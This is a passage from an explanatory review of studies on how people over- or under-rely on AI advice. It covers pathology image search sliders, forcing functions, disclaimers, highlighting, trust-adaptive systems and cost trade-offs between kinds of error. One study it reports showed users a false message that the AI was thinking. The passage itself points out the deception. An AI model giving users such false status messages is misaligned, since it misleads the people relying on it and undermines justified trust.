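- select useful results, to search around the average of their coordinates
- move a slider, to ask for more or less of a feature such as fused glands

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which features appeared in each of 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier then found the boundary that best separated images with the feature from images without it. Moving the slider shifts the search at right angles to that boundary, towards images with more of the feature. When other pathologists compared results without knowing which ones came from a slider, they found more of the requested feature in the slider's results 99% of the time.

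In the main study, 12 pathologists assessed six prostate images that experts had disagreed about, three with the refinement tools and three with a plain list of similar images. They trusted the system more with the tools, rating its results as more useful (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7) and the system itself as more capable (6.0, compared with 4.7). Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, but with only 36 assessments for each interface, the study could easily have missed a difference.

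The sliders sometimes failed visibly. At its highest setting, the fused-gland slider returned some harmless tissue with small dots that looked similar. Adjusting the sliders can also make a hunch look like evidence, which is harder to notice. The extent of gland fusion helps distinguish grade 3 prostate cancer from the more serious grade 4, so a pathologist who asks for more fused glands will tend to see more grade 4 cases. Those cases are useful for comparison, but their number is not evidence about the patient.

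### Asking for more detail

An interface can also start with a simple answer and give details on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) reports two studies that support starting simply. In the first, users expected a system that explained itself step by step to perform better than one that didn't, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the step-by-step feedback was distracting and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked. The second study suggested that people may benefit from simplified feedback that hides possible errors and helps them form such rules.

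Hiding possible errors may help someone learn how a system usually behaves, but it removes a warning they might need in an unusual case. Offering details on request can't replace that warning, because many people never ask for them. Most participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, for example, never opened a source. A safer interface would hide the system's reasoning until the user asks for it, but always display a warning when confidence is low.

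### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

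Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. With the forcing functions, participants had to click a button to see it, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds. The three functions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Condition | Right choices, all meals | Right choices when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
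|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing functions | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and people's accuracy on those rose by 19 points, which on its own would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. This implies that people did about five points worse on the meals the AI got right, although the estimate is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted. Even with forcing functions, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

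Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing functions helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people both removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing functions and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, which is not a significant difference. Both groups improved considerably at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the benefit was unequal only on the harder task of getting both choices right.

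Participants found the system more complex with forcing functions. They also tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system less. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the features that protect people from errors.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which participants estimated the number of beans. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled how good the advice was, and on the logic questions half of it was wrong. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw one changed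 version:

- a disclaimer at the end, reminding people to verify the information
- highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument or calculation that supported an answer without stating it

The table shows how often people whose first answer differed from the advice adopted it when it was unhelpful (over-reliance) or rejected it when it was helpful (under-reliance). For the jars, advice counted as helpful if following it would have brought the person closer to the true number, and as adopted if the person moved more than halfway towards the advice.

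| Advice | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Answer left out | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting words and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced over-reliance, while under-reliance rose, but not significantly. On the jars, leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance but seems to have made many people give up on good advice. Bo and colleagues list the increase in under-reliance from 20% to 55% as not significant. But if any movement towards the advice counts as adopting it, the increase is from 9% to 33% and highly significant. To use this advice, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

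The disclaimer was the only change that reduced both errors on the logic questions, though neither reduction was statistically significant by itself. The rate of adopting right advice divided by the rate of adopting wrong advice did improve significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62. But this result only just reached significance and was one of nine comparisons on the logic questions, so it may be due to chance. The improvement did not recur with the jars. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it.

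None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. One reason is that only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so many people who followed wrong advice would still have been wrong if they had kept their own answer. Across all groups, accuracy rose to 46% after the advice. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

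People's confidence did not reliably show when they had made a mistake. On the logic questions, it rose more when they decided wrongly whether to rely on the AI than when they decided correctly. The disclaimer did somewhat better, because people who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was wrong. Leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the jars, relative to their first attempt.

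All four groups answered alone first, which is itself a forcing function, so the changes might have larger effects in ordinary use.

### Adapting to the user's trust

The interventions so far treat every user alike, although a warning that helps someone who trusts the AI too much may harm someone who already ignores it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a system that changes its behaviour according to the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person answered 30 problems, both before and after seeing a simulated AI's prediction and confidence score. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

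Trust ratings predicted whether people would accept the AI's answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These are correlations, so the doctors who trusted the AI most may also have differed in skill.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. In the final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them used the adaptive system.

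| Measure, when the user and AI first disagreed | Standard version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Adopted wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These results are promising, but selecting moments by trust level weakens the comparison, because the adaptive system may itself have changed who reported low or high trust. In an earlier experiment, people had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever they saw a supporting explanation, so the delay could have contributed to the benefit.

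Delay alone had mixed effects. A ten-second pause before people could answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. The message was also false, because the system did no extra work, and users who found out would have good reason to trust it less.

A commercial system is unlikely to ask users to rate their trust after every decision, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. If trust is high at 20 of 100 moments and the system flags 20 moments, ten of them correctly, its F1 is 0.5. The system then gives no help at ten moments when the user trusts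 the AI too readily, and at ten others it shows reasons to doubt the AI that the user may not need. If the user already trusts the AI too little at some of the wrongly flagged moments, the system will probably make the under-reliance worse.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested showing explanations to everyone, as a system would if it judged every user to have low trust, though they did not test the effect of wrong trust estimates. Showing everyone explanations made decisions in the diagnosis task less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust users did worse if they always saw reasons to doubt it than if they saw none.

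Even a perfect estimate of trust wouldn't show whether that trust is justified. A user who gives a trust rating of 9 to an AI that is right 95% of the time may need no correction. A better rule would compare the user's trust with the AI's likely accuracy on the current case. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest something similar and also recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

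### Introductions and feedback

A simpler approach is to explain the system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in October 2025 with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, but did not make their own diagnoses.

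Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no clear difference. The group that learned about the weakness and the group that saw no examples differed in their ratings of individual predictions, though not consistently. The introductions had no significant effect on questionnaire scores for trust in the system as a whole, after adjusting for prior differences such as people's general willingness to trust AI.

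Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but their measure of calibration can exaggerate the effect of the cases. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust in the predictions was. The study measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw. If everyone gave every prediction 70%, people who saw a set where the AI was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw a set where it was 50% accurate would be 20 points off, even if nobody had noticed any difference. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is a better sign of how much people noticed.

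Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people who got immediate feedback learned to correct overconfident scores within 50 trials. An introduction may give people a reasonable starting point, but they need to learn how cases turned out before they can adjust their reliance. A clinic could send doctors the laboratory results for lesions on which they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. If doctors saw results only for lesions they had removed, they would get a distorted picture, because they would rarely learn about melanomas that both they and the AI had missed.

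### Different help for different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares the same kinds of help on two tasks. In one experiment, 100 students worked out which shape completed a visual pattern. In another, 80 students answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Each condition had 20 people, and the AI, where it was used, was right on six of the ten problems. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

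| Help shown | Puzzles: agreed when AI right | Puzzles: corrected AI's error | Logic: agreed when AI right | Logic: corrected AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the logic questions, a language model's explanations improved both measures. People who saw them got 72.5% of answers right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. On the puzzles, the kinds of help did not differ significantly, so the low rate of correction with explanations may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that explanations can hide errors in one task and reveal them in another.

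One possible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into an image. The experiments can't confirm this, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. The probabilities for the logic questions were also less useful, because they were often very high even when the answer was wrong.

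The puzzle results also suggest a way to delegate only some decisions to the system. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the system had decided a puzzle whenever its most likely answer was far enough ahead of the next in probability, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided every puzzle themselves. Per 100 puzzles, this policy would have gained about 11.5 correct answers where people had rejected correct advice, and lost about 2.5 where people had spotted the system's error. But the calculation reused existing answers, so it doesn't show how people would behave if they knew the system was deciding some puzzles for them.

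### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose an intervention prevents ten wrong adoptions and causes 15 wrong rejections. If a wrong adoption costs *A* and a wrong rejection costs *R*, the intervention helps only if

10*A* > 15*R*

so a wrong adoption has to be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Which error is worse can depend on what the AI recommends. Take the earlier assumption that missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy:

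- If the AI says "benign", a wrong adoption is a missed melanoma and a wrong rejection is an unnecessary biopsy. The intervention prevents 90 units of harm and causes 15.
- If the AI says "melanoma", the costs are reversed. The intervention prevents 10 units of harm and causes 135.

A forced pause with these effects should therefore appear only when the AI says "benign".

As with hedges, whether highlighting helps overall also depends on how often the AI is right. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 14. If the AI is right in 50 of 100 disagreements, there would be nine fewer wrong adoptions and seven more wrong rejections. If the AI is right in 90, there would be 1.8 fewer wrong adoptions and 12.6 more wrong rejections. The table shows how many times worse a wrong adoption must be than a wrong rejection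 for each change to be worthwhile, assuming people respond as they did in the experiment.

| Change to the advice | AI right in 50 of 100 disagreements | AI right in 90 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Answer left out | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The time an intervention takes from the user also counts. Suppose a wrong adoption wastes 60 minutes and a wrong rejection wastes 20. An intervention that prevents ten wrong adoptions but causes 15 wrong rejections saves 300 minutes. If it also adds two minutes to each of 200 decisions, it takes 400 minutes, and the user loses 100 minutes overall. If the designer limits it to the 50 least certain outputs, where it prevents eight wrong adoptions and causes eight wrong rejections, it saves 320 minutes and takes 100, so the user gains 220.
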